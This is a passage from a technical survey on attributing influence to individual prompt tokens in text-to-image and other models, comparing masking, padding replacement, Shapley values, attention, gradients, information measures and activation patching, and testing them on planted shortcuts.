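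Deleting a word also moves the later words forward and may leave an unfamiliar kind of caption. *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) has an example that gives some idea of how large these effects are. For the prompt "a respected doctor at the hospital", a classifier labelled 16 percent of the pictures as female. Without "doctor" the share rose to 53.3 percent, and without "hospital" it fell to zero. Removing "a", "at" or "the" shifted the share by about 3 to 4 percentage points. Those words carry no information about sex, so shifts of that size are probably noise or a reaction to the broken phrase.

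Masking keeps every other word in place, but the placeholder also has to be checked. A vector of zeros may be an input the network has never received. The empty prompt is a more natural baseline for removing all the words at once, and *llmSHAP* (2025) uses it for this in language models. Image models trained for classifier-free guidance have received many empty prompts, but usually no prompts with a masked word in the middle. A supposedly neutral word such as "coloured" keeps the grammar intact, but the model may associate it with bright or mixed colours.

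### Changing a word or changing its vector

A researcher can make any of these changes before the text encoder, by editing the text and encoding the new prompt, or after it, by encoding the original prompt and overwriting one token's vector. Replacing a word gives the same result either way if the encoder is a look-up table, but the results can differ if it produces contextual embeddings, because other tokens' vectors may also contain information about that word.

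Overwriting a token's vector can produce a false sign of a shortcut. Suppose a researcher encodes "a blue circle" and replaces only the vector for "circle" with the one from "a red circle". The picture may turn red because the encoder copied the colour from "red" into that vector, even if the word "circle" itself has no effect on colour. To test whether the shape word controls the colour, the researcher has to change "circle" to "triangle" in the text. Overwriting vectors can then help to find where the colour information went.

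A vector with less context makes a cleaner replacement. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) describes averaging a token's vectors over many sentences. One version averages only over sentences where the token is in the same position. Position matters because the vectors encode it. In a test on 230,000 tokens with three encoders, the researchers could recover the exact position of most tokens from their vectors. A vector moved from second place to fifth may therefore still encode second place.

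### What padding tokens carry

Padding is a common placeholder. Image generators usually expect a fixed-length prompt, so the software fills unused positions with a special token. In *Padding Tone*, Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025) tested whether these tokens affect the picture.

They encoded each prompt with its padding, and separately encoded a sequence of only padding. The vectors from the padding-only sequence, which they call clean pads, contain nothing from the prompt. They then generated pictures from two versions of each encoded prompt, one with its padding replaced by clean pads and the other with its words replaced by clean pads. They ran six models on 500 prompts with ten seeds each.

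The table gives KID, a score that compares the statistics of two sets of pictures. A lower KID means the pictures are closer to those generated from the full prompt.

| Model | Text encoder | Only the words kept | Only the padding kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX | frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | trained with the image model | 0.88 | 4.53 |
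| LLaMA-UNet | adapted with the image model | 7.37 | 0.48 |

With a frozen encoder, the encoded padding contained almost no information about the prompt. Stable Diffusion XL, the sixth model, behaved the same way. In LLaMA-UNet, the padding alone reproduced the usual pictures better than the words did. Only two models had encoders trained on image generation, so the comparison alone is weak evidence that this training causes padding to carry information. But when Toker and colleagues reduced the strength of LLaMA-UNet's adaptation, fewer padding tokens carried information, which supports that explanation.

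FLUX needed a second test because its layers update the text vectors while the picture forms, which could add information to the padding. Toker and colleagues repeated the replacement before every attention block at every denoising step, then used CLIP to score how well the pictures matched the prompt. The full prompt and the words alone both scored 0.33, while the padding alone scored 0.22 and clean pads scored 0.10. Removing the padding therefore didn't lower the score, but it did change some visual details, reducing similarity to the original pictures from 1 to 0.91. This shows that removing a token can have almost no effect even when it carries information about the prompt, because other tokens carry the same information.

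*Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) later found a larger role for padding in a different task, editing a picture using a reference image. Copying only the padding activations from one run to another transferred colour and style nearly as often as copying those of all the text tokens, while copying only those of the instruction's words transferred almost nothing. *Seg4Diff* (2025) also found that when the prompt is empty, attention maps link individual padding tokens to distinct regions of the picture.

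To remove "blue" after the encoder in the shapes experiment, a researcher should take the placeholder from a separately encoded sequence of padding and also replace the prompt's own padding. Models with a CLIP encoder need a further precaution, because overwriting the vector for "blue" could leave the colour unchanged if the token that marks the end of the text still carries it. When Toker and colleagues kept only that token in Stable Diffusion 2, the CLIP score was 0.31, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt.

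### Pictures from single tokens

Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, tested what information individual tokens carry. They encoded a whole prompt, kept the vector of one token, replaced all the others with clean pads and generated a picture. A vision-language model then checked whether the picture showed the word or phrase the token came from. They tested FLUX-schnell, FLUX-dev, SDXL-Turbo and SANA on 1,053 prompts with five seeds each. The main results are for FLUX-schnell, which relies mostly on T5.

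In 89 percent of cases, at least one token produced the whole item on its own. "Pelican", for example, splits into three tokens, and only "lic" gave a pelican. Among items with several tokens, 52 percent of the tokens did not produce the item on their own. Masking these tokens in 339 prompts raised accuracy from 83.5 to 87.0 percent, which Kaplan and colleagues describe as 21 percent fewer failures. Failures fell from about 56 prompts to 44, so the improvement is based on few cases.

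If the tokenizer splits a rare colour name into pieces, changing one piece may have no effect while another alone determines the colour. To measure the word's influence, researchers should change all the pieces together as one unit.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether one item's vectors contain information about another item. For example, they generated one picture from "pool" as encoded in "a pool by a table", and another from "pool" encoded alone. If a table appeared only in the first picture, they counted this as information flowing between the items. This happened in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs, or 10.7 percent. In "a green dog", the picture generated from the vector for "dog" showed no green.

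This suggests that a colour usually stays with its own word in FLUX, but the percentage is rough. The judge's labels matched people's in only 81 percent of about 50 such cases, and with so few true positives, even a modest false-alarm rate would inflate the count. The test also covered only nouns and adjectives, so it does not conflict with the earlier finding that T5 moved spatial relations into a shape word's vector.

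The encoder also matters. SANA's encoder passes information only from earlier words to later ones, and the rate of flow was 17.5 percent. In SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP, 55 percent of items had no token that was sufficient alone, but the end token by itself produced a picture matching the whole prompt 62 percent of the time.

Sometimes the flow causes the error. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts in which context misleads the model, such as "bats fly around a baseball stadium", which can produce baseball bats. FLUX-schnell failed on 94 percent of them, partly because they had selected prompts that caused errors. When they replaced the affected vectors with ones encoded without the misleading context, the failure rate fell to 14 percent. The network could draw the animal, and most of the errors arose in the encoder.

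With closed models, researchers can change only the words. Kaplan and colleagues replaced cues such as "baseball" with "football" in prompts for Google's Nano-Banana. In 26 percent of the prompts, the intended meaning appeared after the swap but not before. This shows that the cue word mattered, but it can't show whether the encoder or a later part of the model was responsible.

### When two words carry the same information

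Changing one word at a time can miss an influence that two words share. Suppose the prompt is "a red circle" and either "red" or "circle" is enough to make the model produce red. The chance of red is 1 with either or both words and 0.5 with neither. Masking only one of them leaves the chance at 1 because the other is still in the prompt. This leave-one-out test therefore gives each word an influence of 0, although masking both would lower the chance by 0.5.

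The same thing happens with large models. *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* describes a prompt that produced only pictures of men. Every word scored zero because the model still produced pictures of men whichever single word the researchers removed. They had to remove words in pairs to get an informative result.

The Shapley value, from game theory, handles this by averaging over every order in which the words could enter the prompt. For $n$ words in the set $N$, the value of word $i$ is

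$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

where $S$ runs over all subsets of the other words. If "red" enters first, it raises the chance by 0.5. If it enters second, it adds nothing. The average is 0.25, and the same holds for "circle". The two values add up to 0.5, the total effect of both words.

| Model | $v$: neither word | $v$: only "red" | $v$: only "circle" | $v$: both | Leave-one-out: colour, shape | Shapley: colour, shape |
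|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Either word is enough | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Shape-word shortcut | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |

The Shapley value shows that "circle" influences the second model, but not that the model has learned a shortcut. The model may use "circle" to guess the colour only when the prompt doesn't give one, which is reasonable if most training circles are red, and still draw "a blue circle" blue. No prompt in the table contains the word "blue", so these values can't distinguish this behaviour from a shortcut.

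Replacing words with their alternatives gives a better test than masking them. The four prompts are then "a blue triangle", "a red triangle", "a blue circle" and "a red circle", which are all ordinary captions, and the middle two are the conflict prompts. Under the true rule the chances of red are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the colour word has a Shapley value of 1 and the shape word has 0. If a model's chances are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, the values are 0.4 and 0.6, so the shape word influences the colour more than the colour word does. The choice of baseline matters as much for Shapley values as for single changes. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) makes the same point in general terms and proves that exact Shapley values can violate a consistency condition when features are redundant.

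The main drawback is the number of pictures required. A prompt of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets, so three words need 8 prompts and ten words need 1,024. At 100 seeds each, the ten-word prompt requires 102,400 pictures. Grouping words reduces this number. For example, a researcher who cares only about colour and shape can leave the filler in place and use four prompts.

For longer prompts, researchers sample the subsets. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) does this for language models. The sample includes every prompt with exactly one token missing, plus a random selection of others. The method compares each response with the response to the full prompt, and scores a token by the average similarity when it is present minus the average when it is absent. An image experiment could use the same procedure with a readout in place of text similarity.

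This score only approximates the Shapley value, even if the sample includes every subset, because it weights all subsets equally while the Shapley formula weights them by size. If any one of three words were enough for red, each would have a Shapley value of 0.167, but equal weighting gives 0.125. If the sample contains only the prompts with one token missing, redundant words get 0 again. Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested the score by inserting random words into prompts. These words should have mattered little, but the real words scored on average only 0.033 higher, compared with a gap of 0.017 for randomly assigned scores.

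If the model produces a new random output each time the same subset comes up, the values may not add up to the total effect. *llmSHAP* avoids this by storing each subset's output and reusing it. In an image experiment, researchers can generate the pictures for each subset once, from the same list of seeds. The values then add up exactly for that sample, though they still contain sampling error.

### Masking filler words in a forecasting model

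In *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used masking to check whether a model had learned the content of its captions or only their wording. Their diffusion model, TADiff, forecasts a time series from its past values and a text about its future, such as "The trend direction is up." They used templates to generate the captions for two of their datasets, electricity transformer readings and exchange rates, so the model might have learned to depend on the fixed phrases.

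They sorted the tokens by hand into relevant and irrelevant groups. In the example, "trend", "direction" and "up" are relevant, while "The", "is" and the full stop are irrelevant. They then masked different shares of each group and measured the forecast error. Masking 70 percent of the irrelevant tokens reduced accuracy about as much as masking 10 percent of the relevant ones.

This is good evidence that the forecasts don't depend mainly on the filler. It also makes it unlikely that masking caused most of the damage by making the text look strange, since masking filler makes it look strange too.

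However, the test is of little use for finding shortcuts among the meaningful words. In the shapes dataset, the colour word and the shape word are both relevant. A model that draws every circle red whatever the colour word would pass the test, because masking "a" would not make its output worse and masking "circle" would make it much worse. Gu and colleagues also ran the test only on real pairs of captions and outcomes, where any correlation from training probably still held.

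Redundancy in the captions also complicates the result. A caption can describe both the overall trend and the trend within each segment, and these will often agree. The model could take the overall direction from the words about the segments, in which case masking the word for the overall trend would increase forecast error only slightly. Forecast error can't show whether this happened, because it combines every feature of the series into one number.

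Masking filler makes the results slightly worse, perhaps because the model depends a little on the template, or because it uses filler positions to hold information about other words, as FLUX does with padding. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) argues for the second explanation in large image models, mainly the Qwen-Image family. TADiff compresses the whole caption into one vector before the forecasting network receives it, so there is no single token's vector to overwrite at that point.

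A stronger test would change "up" to "down" in the caption, keep the rest of the caption, the history and the seed fixed, and measure only the direction of the forecast. Gu and colleagues' synthetic dataset suits this test well because their program draws the trend direction at random and can compute the correct future for the altered caption.

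## Reading token influence from inside the model

Changing the prompt shows what a word does, but every change requires a new batch of pictures. A researcher with access to the network can also estimate influence from its internal values, sometimes in a single run. The main methods use attention weights, gradients, denoising errors, or activations copied from one run to another, and all of them can attribute influence to the wrong word.

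### Attention maps

At each denoising step, every cross-attention layer gives each location in the picture a set of weights over the prompt's tokens. A layer usually has several heads, each of which computes its own weights. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, proposed an early way to combine them. They enlarge all the weight maps to the size of the picture and add them up:

$$D_k(u)=\sum_{t}\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\tilde A^{(l,h)}_{t,k}(u)$$

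Here $\tilde A^{(l,h)}_{t,k}(u)$ is the enlarged weight that location $u$ gives to token $k$ at step $t$, in head $h$ of layer $l$. Producing the map takes little computation beyond generating the picture, since the network computes these weights anyway.

Tang and colleagues tested the maps by checking whether a noun's map covered the right object in pictures from Stable Diffusion 2. On realistic prompts, the overlap with hand-drawn outlines was 64.8 percent, compared with 20.4 percent for a mask covering the whole picture. This is good evidence that the maps locate objects, but not that changing the word would change the object. Human raters also judged maps for other kinds of words, but they could set aside words that were too abstract, such as "the", so the study provides little evidence about filler words.

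Attention maps show how much weight the model gives each token, but not how much each token affects the image. Suppose an image patch gives 60 percent of its weight to "circle", 30 percent to "red" and 10 percent to "a", but only the value vector for "red" contains colour information. The map ranks "circle" first, although that token has no effect on the colour. The weights must also sum to one, so some tokens receive attention even when the prompt has no effect on the image.

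A word's vector may also contain information from other words in the prompt. Kaplan and colleagues generated pictures using only the vector for "runway" from a full prompt. The pictures showed a fashion runway if the prompt mentioned a businesswoman and an airport runway if it mentioned a businessman. An attention map for "runway" could not show that another word had determined the kind of runway.

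Adding up all the steps also causes a problem, because the text may matter only in some of them. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes a test on a version of FLUX that generates a picture in four steps. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 percent of pictures, but suppressing them in the last two never removed it. Keeping the steps separate is therefore better. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) addresses a similar problem with attention heads by taking into account how strongly each one responds to a given concept. This could leave out heads that have little to do with colour, but the result is still a map of where the model attends.

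### Gradients

A gradient measures how much a feature of the output would change if a token's vector changed slightly. The feature $f$ has to vary smoothly, so it could be the average of red minus blue inside the shape, but not a yes-or-no readout. The simplest score for token $i$, with vector $e_i$, is the length of its gradient, $\lVert\nabla_{e_i}f\rVert$.

Tang and colleagues decided against gradients because a full map would require a backward pass for every pixel across all the denoising steps. A single number such as the shape's colour needs only one backward pass per picture, but that pass still goes back through every step, which uses a lot of memory. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, also point out that such long chains of steps can make gradients unstable.

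A gradient can be zero even when a word matters. Take the earlier model in which either "red" or "circle" is enough to produce red. Let $a$ and $b$ run from 0 to 1 as the vectors for the two words move from a placeholder to the real word, and suppose the chance of red is

$$f=0.5+0.5\,(a+b-ab)$$

The slope with respect to $a$ is $0.5(1-b)$, which is zero when both words are present. By symmetry, "circle" also gets zero, as in the leave-one-out test. Researchers call this saturation.

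Integrated gradients deal with saturation by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline $e'$ to the real vectors $e$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(e_i-e'_i)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{e_i}f\big(e'+s(e-e')\big)\,ds$$

In the example, each word gets 0.25, which is also its Shapley value. The scores always add up to the total difference between the prompt and the baseline. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses this property at each step of a model that writes text by filling in masked words, so the prompt tokens' scores at a step add up exactly to the effect of inserting the prompt. A correct total does not guarantee that each token's share is right, though. The method also takes more compute, because each point on the path needs its own backward pass, and researchers typically use 30 to 1,000 points.

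The baseline matters here as much as it does for masking. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) recommends the mask token for models trained to fill in masked words, because those models have learned to treat it as missing information. Most other models have no such token. Even with a good baseline, the intermediate points on the path are blends of two vectors, and the model was never trained on such blends.

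For the shapes dataset, an ordinary caption makes a better baseline because the path then has a familiar prompt at each end. On a path from "a blue triangle" to "a red circle", the scores divide the change in colour between the colour word and the shape word. If the text encoder produces contextual embeddings, the gradient should be taken with respect to the encoder's input vectors, so that information the encoder copies from one word to another counts towards the word it came from.

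### Information from denoising errors

The previous section's cheapest measure was the difference between the network's noise estimates for two prompts. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, show how to turn differences of this kind into an amount of information. Let $y$ be the word of interest, $c$ the rest of the prompt, and $x_\alpha$ the picture with noise added at level $\alpha$, the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. The information that $y$ adds about picture $x$ is

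$$i(x;y\mid c)=\frac12\int\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha\mid c)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha\mid y,c)\rVert^2\Big]\,d\alpha$$

This is the reduction in denoising error due to the word, summed over all noise levels. For a perfect denoiser, it equals $\log p(x\mid y,c)-\log p(x\mid c)$. Kong and colleagues generally prefer a second version, which replaces the difference in brackets with $\lVert\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha\mid c)-\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha\mid y,c)\rVert^2$. This version has the same average, varies less and is never negative.

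Kong and colleagues compared conditional information with attention by omitting words from the captions of real pictures and regenerating the pictures. Conditional information was much better than attention at predicting how much a picture would change. For example, "bed" had low conditional information in a caption about a woman in a hospital, and omitting it had little effect because the model put her on a bed anyway. Both measures were good at predicting which pixels would change when the change was local, but poor when it affected the whole picture.

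The hospital bed example shows that this measure has the same weakness as deleting a word. The next table applies the formula to the shapes dataset at $q=0.95$, assuming perfect estimates. The values are in bits and count only information about colour. Both models have learned to handle prompts with a word missing, and the shortcut model draws 95 percent of circles red, matching the training data.

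| Picture | Word and context | True rule | Shape-word shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | "red", given "circle" | 0.07 | 0 |
| Red circle | "circle", given "red" | 0 | 0.93 |
| Blue circle | "blue", given "circle" | 4.32 | 0 |
| Blue circle | "circle", given "blue" | 0 | −3.32 |

Under the true rule, "red" adds almost nothing to "circle", even though the model would generate a blue circle if the word changed to "blue". Pictures of blue circles separate the two rules much more clearly. The negative value in the last row means that "circle" leads the shortcut model to predict the wrong colour. The non-negative version would hide this.

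The drawing program can supply the blue circle, so the test doesn't require the model to generate any pictures. But the integral covers the whole picture, so it also includes the information that "circle" gives about shape. To isolate colour, a researcher can repeat the calculation for the same circle drawn in red and subtract one result from the other, since the shape contributes equally to both.

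Kong and colleagues' measure does not separate what a word contributes alone from what it shares with other words. Dewan, Zawar and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, attempt this for two words by dividing their joint information into four parts:

$$i(y_1,y_2;x)=r+u_1+u_2+s$$

Here $r$ is redundant information, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are unique to each word, and $s$ is synergy, which comes only from the combination. They define redundancy as

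$$r=\min_i\big[-\log p(y_i)\big]-\min_i\big[-\log p(y_i\mid x)\big]$$

and obtain the other parts by subtraction. They estimate the integrals from 50 noise samples, on a single GPU.

Dewan and colleagues use redundancy to look for learned associations. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, "doctor" had a normalised redundancy of 0.871 with "male" and 0.090 with "female". This matches a familiar stereotype, but the probabilities $p(y_i)$ come from the language model BERT, so some of the difference may reflect BERT's associations.

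The definition also gives a strange result on the control dataset, where $q=0.5$. Suppose the model follows the true rule and we consider only the colour of a red circle. "Red" and "circle" each have a prior probability of one half. Once we know the colour, "red" is certain, while "circle" still has a probability of one half. Redundancy is therefore $1-0=1$ bit, although "circle" carries no information about colour. The unique information is 0 bits for "red" and −1 bit for "circle", and the synergy is 1 bit, so the total is still correct. High redundancy between a colour word and a shape word is thus not evidence of a shortcut. Dewan and colleagues show examples in which removing a redundant word barely changes the picture, but each new case would need the same check. The conditional information of each word is easier to interpret when trying to detect a shortcut.

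### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching changes an internal value and observes the result. A researcher runs the model on a source prompt, stores the value, and copies it into a run on a target prompt with the same seed. For the value $h$ at token $i$ in layer $l$,

$$h^{\,l}_{\text{target},i}\leftarrow h^{\,l}_{\text{source},i}$$

and the network then recomputes everything that depends on it. If the output moves towards the source prompt's output, the copied value affects that feature.

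Suppose a model draws a red circle for "a blue circle" and a blue triangle for "a blue triangle". A researcher takes what one cross-attention layer reads from the shape token in the triangle run and copies it into the same layer in the circle run. If the model then draws a blue circle, it is using that layer's reading of the shape token to set the colour.

Patching copies everything in a vector, including information about other parts of the input. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this in a vision model that counts objects. When researchers copied one object's middle-layer vector from a picture with two objects into a picture with only that object, the model's count rose from one to two. Copying in the opposite direction lowered it from two to one. The object was in both pictures, so its vector must also have carried information about the rest of the scene. Similarly,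 a word's vector after the text encoder may carry information about other words, so overwriting it may change more than that word's contribution.

Blocking a connection can show where the content entered. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* used this method on text tokens that had picked up colour and style from a reference picture. The transfer of colour and style failed when the connection from the reference picture to the text tokens was blocked, but most of it survived when the direct connection from the reference picture to the new picture was blocked instead.

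The order of generation also matters in generators that draw a picture piece by piece instead of denoising it all at once. For these generators, *LOCUS* measures how many of the first pieces a researcher has to patch before half the pictures take on the other prompt's attribute.

The main drawback is cost. Yamamoto and colleagues studied 1,375 components of Stable Diffusion 3.5, and patching each one separately with 100 seeds would take 137,500 pictures. They used attribution patching instead, which estimates all the effects from gradients. Let $w_c$ be the output of component $c$, let $a$ and $b$ be two prompts such as "red door" and "blue door", and let $M$ measure how strongly the evidence favours red over blue. The score is

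$$\text{score}_c=\big\langle w_c(a)-w_c(b),\;\bar g_c\big\rangle$$

where $\bar g_c$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to $w_c$, averaged over 32 points between the two inputs.

To avoid computing a gradient through all the remaining steps, they trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the network's activations at a single step. $M$ is the difference between the log-likelihoods this model assigns to the two answers. They then actually swapped the highest-scoring components and had GPT-5.6 Luna judge whether the picture took on the other prompt's attribute. The table gives the success rates. The middle row comes from a vision-language model that reads the half-finished picture instead of the activations.

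| How they chose the components | 4 swapped | 8 swapped | 16 swapped | 32 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.5% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| Gradients through the half-finished picture | 32.5% | 38.8% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradients through the activations | 56.2% | 65.0% | 81.2% | 86.3% |

The random row shows that changing a few randomly chosen components rarely has this effect, so the gradients identified components that matter. The exact rates are less certain because Yamamoto and colleagues did not check the judge against human labels or repeat the training with other seeds. The method also takes a lot of computation to set up, since the language model needed activations from 500,000 generated pictures. Yamamoto and colleagues' scores suggest, as *DifFRACT* does, that the text matters less in later steps.

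### Testing the methods on planted shortcuts

A ranking of tokens can look convincing and still have little to do with how the model works. Checking the ranking requires a model whose important tokens are already known. Human judgements about which words matter are not a substitute, because the model may rely on different words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, gives this as a reason to test them with planted shortcuts.

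Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in text classifiers. They used two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. To each they added artificial examples, which made the dataset 20 percent larger, by inserting new tokens into existing texts and setting the label by one of three rules:

- **One token.** The presence of one special token means label 0, and the presence of another means label 1.
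- **Two tokens.** The same tokens determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and the label depends on which comes first.

For the rules with more than one token, they also inserted single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so a model couldn't succeed by looking for just one token.

They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. Classifiers trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7 percent accurate on test texts that all contained a shortcut. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50 percent on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. The planted tokens could therefore serve as the correct answer.

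If a rule involves $k$ tokens, a good method should put those tokens in the first $k$ places of its ranking. Precision is the share of those places that they occupy, averaged over the test set $D$:

$$p@k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x)\cap\mathrm{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

They also recorded how far down the ranking one has to go to find all the planted tokens, which can separate methods with similar precision. For example, two methods had precision of 56 and 60 percent, but their mean ranks were 13 and 21, so the second method tended to place one of the two planted tokens much lower.

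The table shows the range of precision across the three datasets for BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the token's vector. LIME masks random sets of words in the prompt and fits a linear model to the results.

| Model and method | One token (%) | Two tokens (%) | Ordered pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 99 | 87–99 | 96–100 |
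| BERT, gradient times input | 29–59 | 35–58 | 31–50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients (mask baseline) | 69–99 | 50–62 | 47–71 |
| BERT, LIME | 98–100 | 59–88 | 71–78 |
| LSTM, gradient length | 37–100 | 50–54 | 51–56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 100 | 35–76 | 81–92 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients (zero baseline) | 99–100 | 67–95 | 80–95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 100 | 66–85 | 66–85 |

Gradient length was clearly the best method for BERT, but for the LSTM it usually found only about half of the tokens in the two-token rules. Gradient times input was perfect on the LSTM's one-token rule but fell as low as 35 percent on a two-token rule, so success on the simplest shortcut is weak evidence of success on harder ones.

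Small implementation choices also affected precision. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length reduced precision to between 34 and 46 percent. For integrated gradients on BERT's ordered pairs in the shorter reviews, changing the baseline from the mask token to the padding token reduced precision from 71 to 14 percent. Each result comes from a single training run, but many of these differences are too large to attribute to chance.

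*GrAInS* (2025) reports that integrated gradients gave the most reliable results when choosing tokens for steering language models and vision-language models. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the BERT results, since the models and the purpose were different, but it is another reason not to assume that a ranking of methods from one setting holds in another.

Later tests have found other weaknesses. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) used pairs of texts with a known difference to test attribution to features inside a language model. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a method ranks a relevant item above an irrelevant one, so guessing scores 0.5. The methods reached 0.792 for sentiment the researchers inserted but only 0.520 for sentiment they deleted. Xie and Al-Moubayed also warn that agreement between attribution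 methods can't replace a causal test.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) describes image classifiers trained with a planted shortcut at four rates. As a classifier relies more on the shortcut, attribution to real concepts should fall. But for one attribution method on pictures of celebrities, it rose sharply when the shortcut was always present and the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures had collapsed.

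Attribution can also help find shortcuts that nobody planted. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) scored the tokens in many texts by gradient length and grouped texts with similar scores. One group contained all 227 texts with a planted two-token rule and no others. In real film reviews, one group consisted almost entirely of reviews that stated a numerical rating, such as "4 / 10", and included half of all such reviews in the sample. Integrated gradients did poorly on the real reviews. A researcher could group a generator's prompts in the same way to see whether one word is unexpectedly important across many of them.

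These tests involve classifiers and language models. Yamamoto and colleagues' swaps are the closest equivalent for image generators, but they don't use a planted shortcut, so nobody knows in advance which tokens the model relies on. The shapes dataset could provide such a shortcut. One model would train at $q=1$ and another at $q=0.5$, and conflict prompts would confirm that the first uses the shape word for colour and the second doesn't. A valid method should then rank "circle" above "blue" for colour in the first model and below it in the second.

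### Tracing a shortcut to attention heads

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a planted shortcut to build and test an attribution method. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. The names appeared in only about 0.3 percent of the training reviews. Inserting the name from the negative reviews into positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84 to 54 percent, and inserting the name from the positive reviews into negative test reviews lowered it from 70 to 33 percent.

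Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points even when each name appeared in 0.1 percent of reviews and only 80 percent of those reviews had the matching label.

To find what caused the shortcut, the researchers replaced the actor's name with a neutral name of the same length and copied the values of one component at a time between the two versions. They used path patching, which controls which later components receive the copied value. A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest direct effect on the label. These heads read information that earlier layers had added at the position of the name. Copying only this pathway into reviews with a neutral name reproduced 57 percent of the shortcut's effect on positive reviews and 69 percent on negative ones.

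Their method, Head-based Token Attribution, scores each token by how much it contributes to the label through such heads:

$$\mathrm{HTA}_i=\sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal H}A^{l,h}_{T,i}\;\mathrm{LD}\big(x_i^{\,l-1}W^{l,h}_{VO}\big)$$

The set $\mathcal H$ contains the heads whose output strongly favours one label. $A^{l,h}_{T,i}$ is the attention that the final position $T$ gives to token $i$, and $x_i^{\,l-1}$ is that token's vector before the layer. The matrix $W_{VO}$ turns this vector into what the head would pass on, and $\mathrm{LD}$ measures how far that favours one label over the other. The score therefore combines how much attention a token receives with how far the information passed on from it favours one label.

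The method needs one forward pass and no gradients, while the paper's version of LIME needed 3,000 passes. The method was about as good as LIME at telling shortcut names from neutral ones, and better than integrated gradients. It also separated the two groups of scores more widely, which makes it easier to choose a threshold.

As a causal check, switching off the selected heads reduced the average loss of accuracy due to a misleading name from 30 to 6 percentage points and hardly changed accuracy on reviews with the original names. Such a test can underestimate a head's importance because later heads sometimes compensate for the missing one.

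The same calculation could improve attention maps for image generators. It would multiply the attention a patch gives each token by the amount of red in that token's value. In the earlier example, "circle" would then score zero, despite receiving 60 percent of the attention. This version would need to be validated separately, since Eshuijs and colleagues tested only actor names in one language model. They also warn that when a model gathers the meaning of a whole sentence at the full stop, the full stop may get the credit. The end token in a CLIP encoder could cause the same error.

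### Proposing tokens and confirming them

Internal methods are fast and prompt changes are more reliable, so it makes sense to use internal methods first and then change the prompts. The researcher starts by scoring every token in both ordinary and conflict prompts with a method that needs little compute, such as the difference in noise estimates or the length of the gradient. The researcher should average these scores over many seeds but keep them separate for each denoising step, and use filler words as the baseline.

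The highest-scoring tokens then go through the previous section's test, which changes words in the prompt and keeps the seeds fixed. For a ten-word prompt and 100 seeds, testing every word takes 1,100 pictures, while testing only the top three takes 400, including the 100 pictures for the original prompt in each case.

If a word passes, patching can show where in the model it affects the image. The first step is to copy the word's vector at the encoder's output, and the second is to patch individual layers or heads, with randomly chosen components as a control. If changing the word in the text has no effect but patching its vector does, the vector probably contains another word's content, and the next step is to change the other words.

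The low-compute method may also have missed influential words, especially when two words carry the same information. A few low-scoring words should therefore be put through the same test, as should pairs of words that often occur together in training. If any of these change the colour, the low-compute scores can't safely rule out words for that model.

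## Writing down the model's rule and measuring its distance from the true one

Tests on single tokens show which words change the colour. A written rule also predicts how often each colour will appear for each prompt, so new pictures can prove it wrong. To write one, a researcher runs every combination of the words, tabulates the outputs, estimates each word's effect, fits several candidate rules and tests the best one on new prompts.

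### Every combination of words

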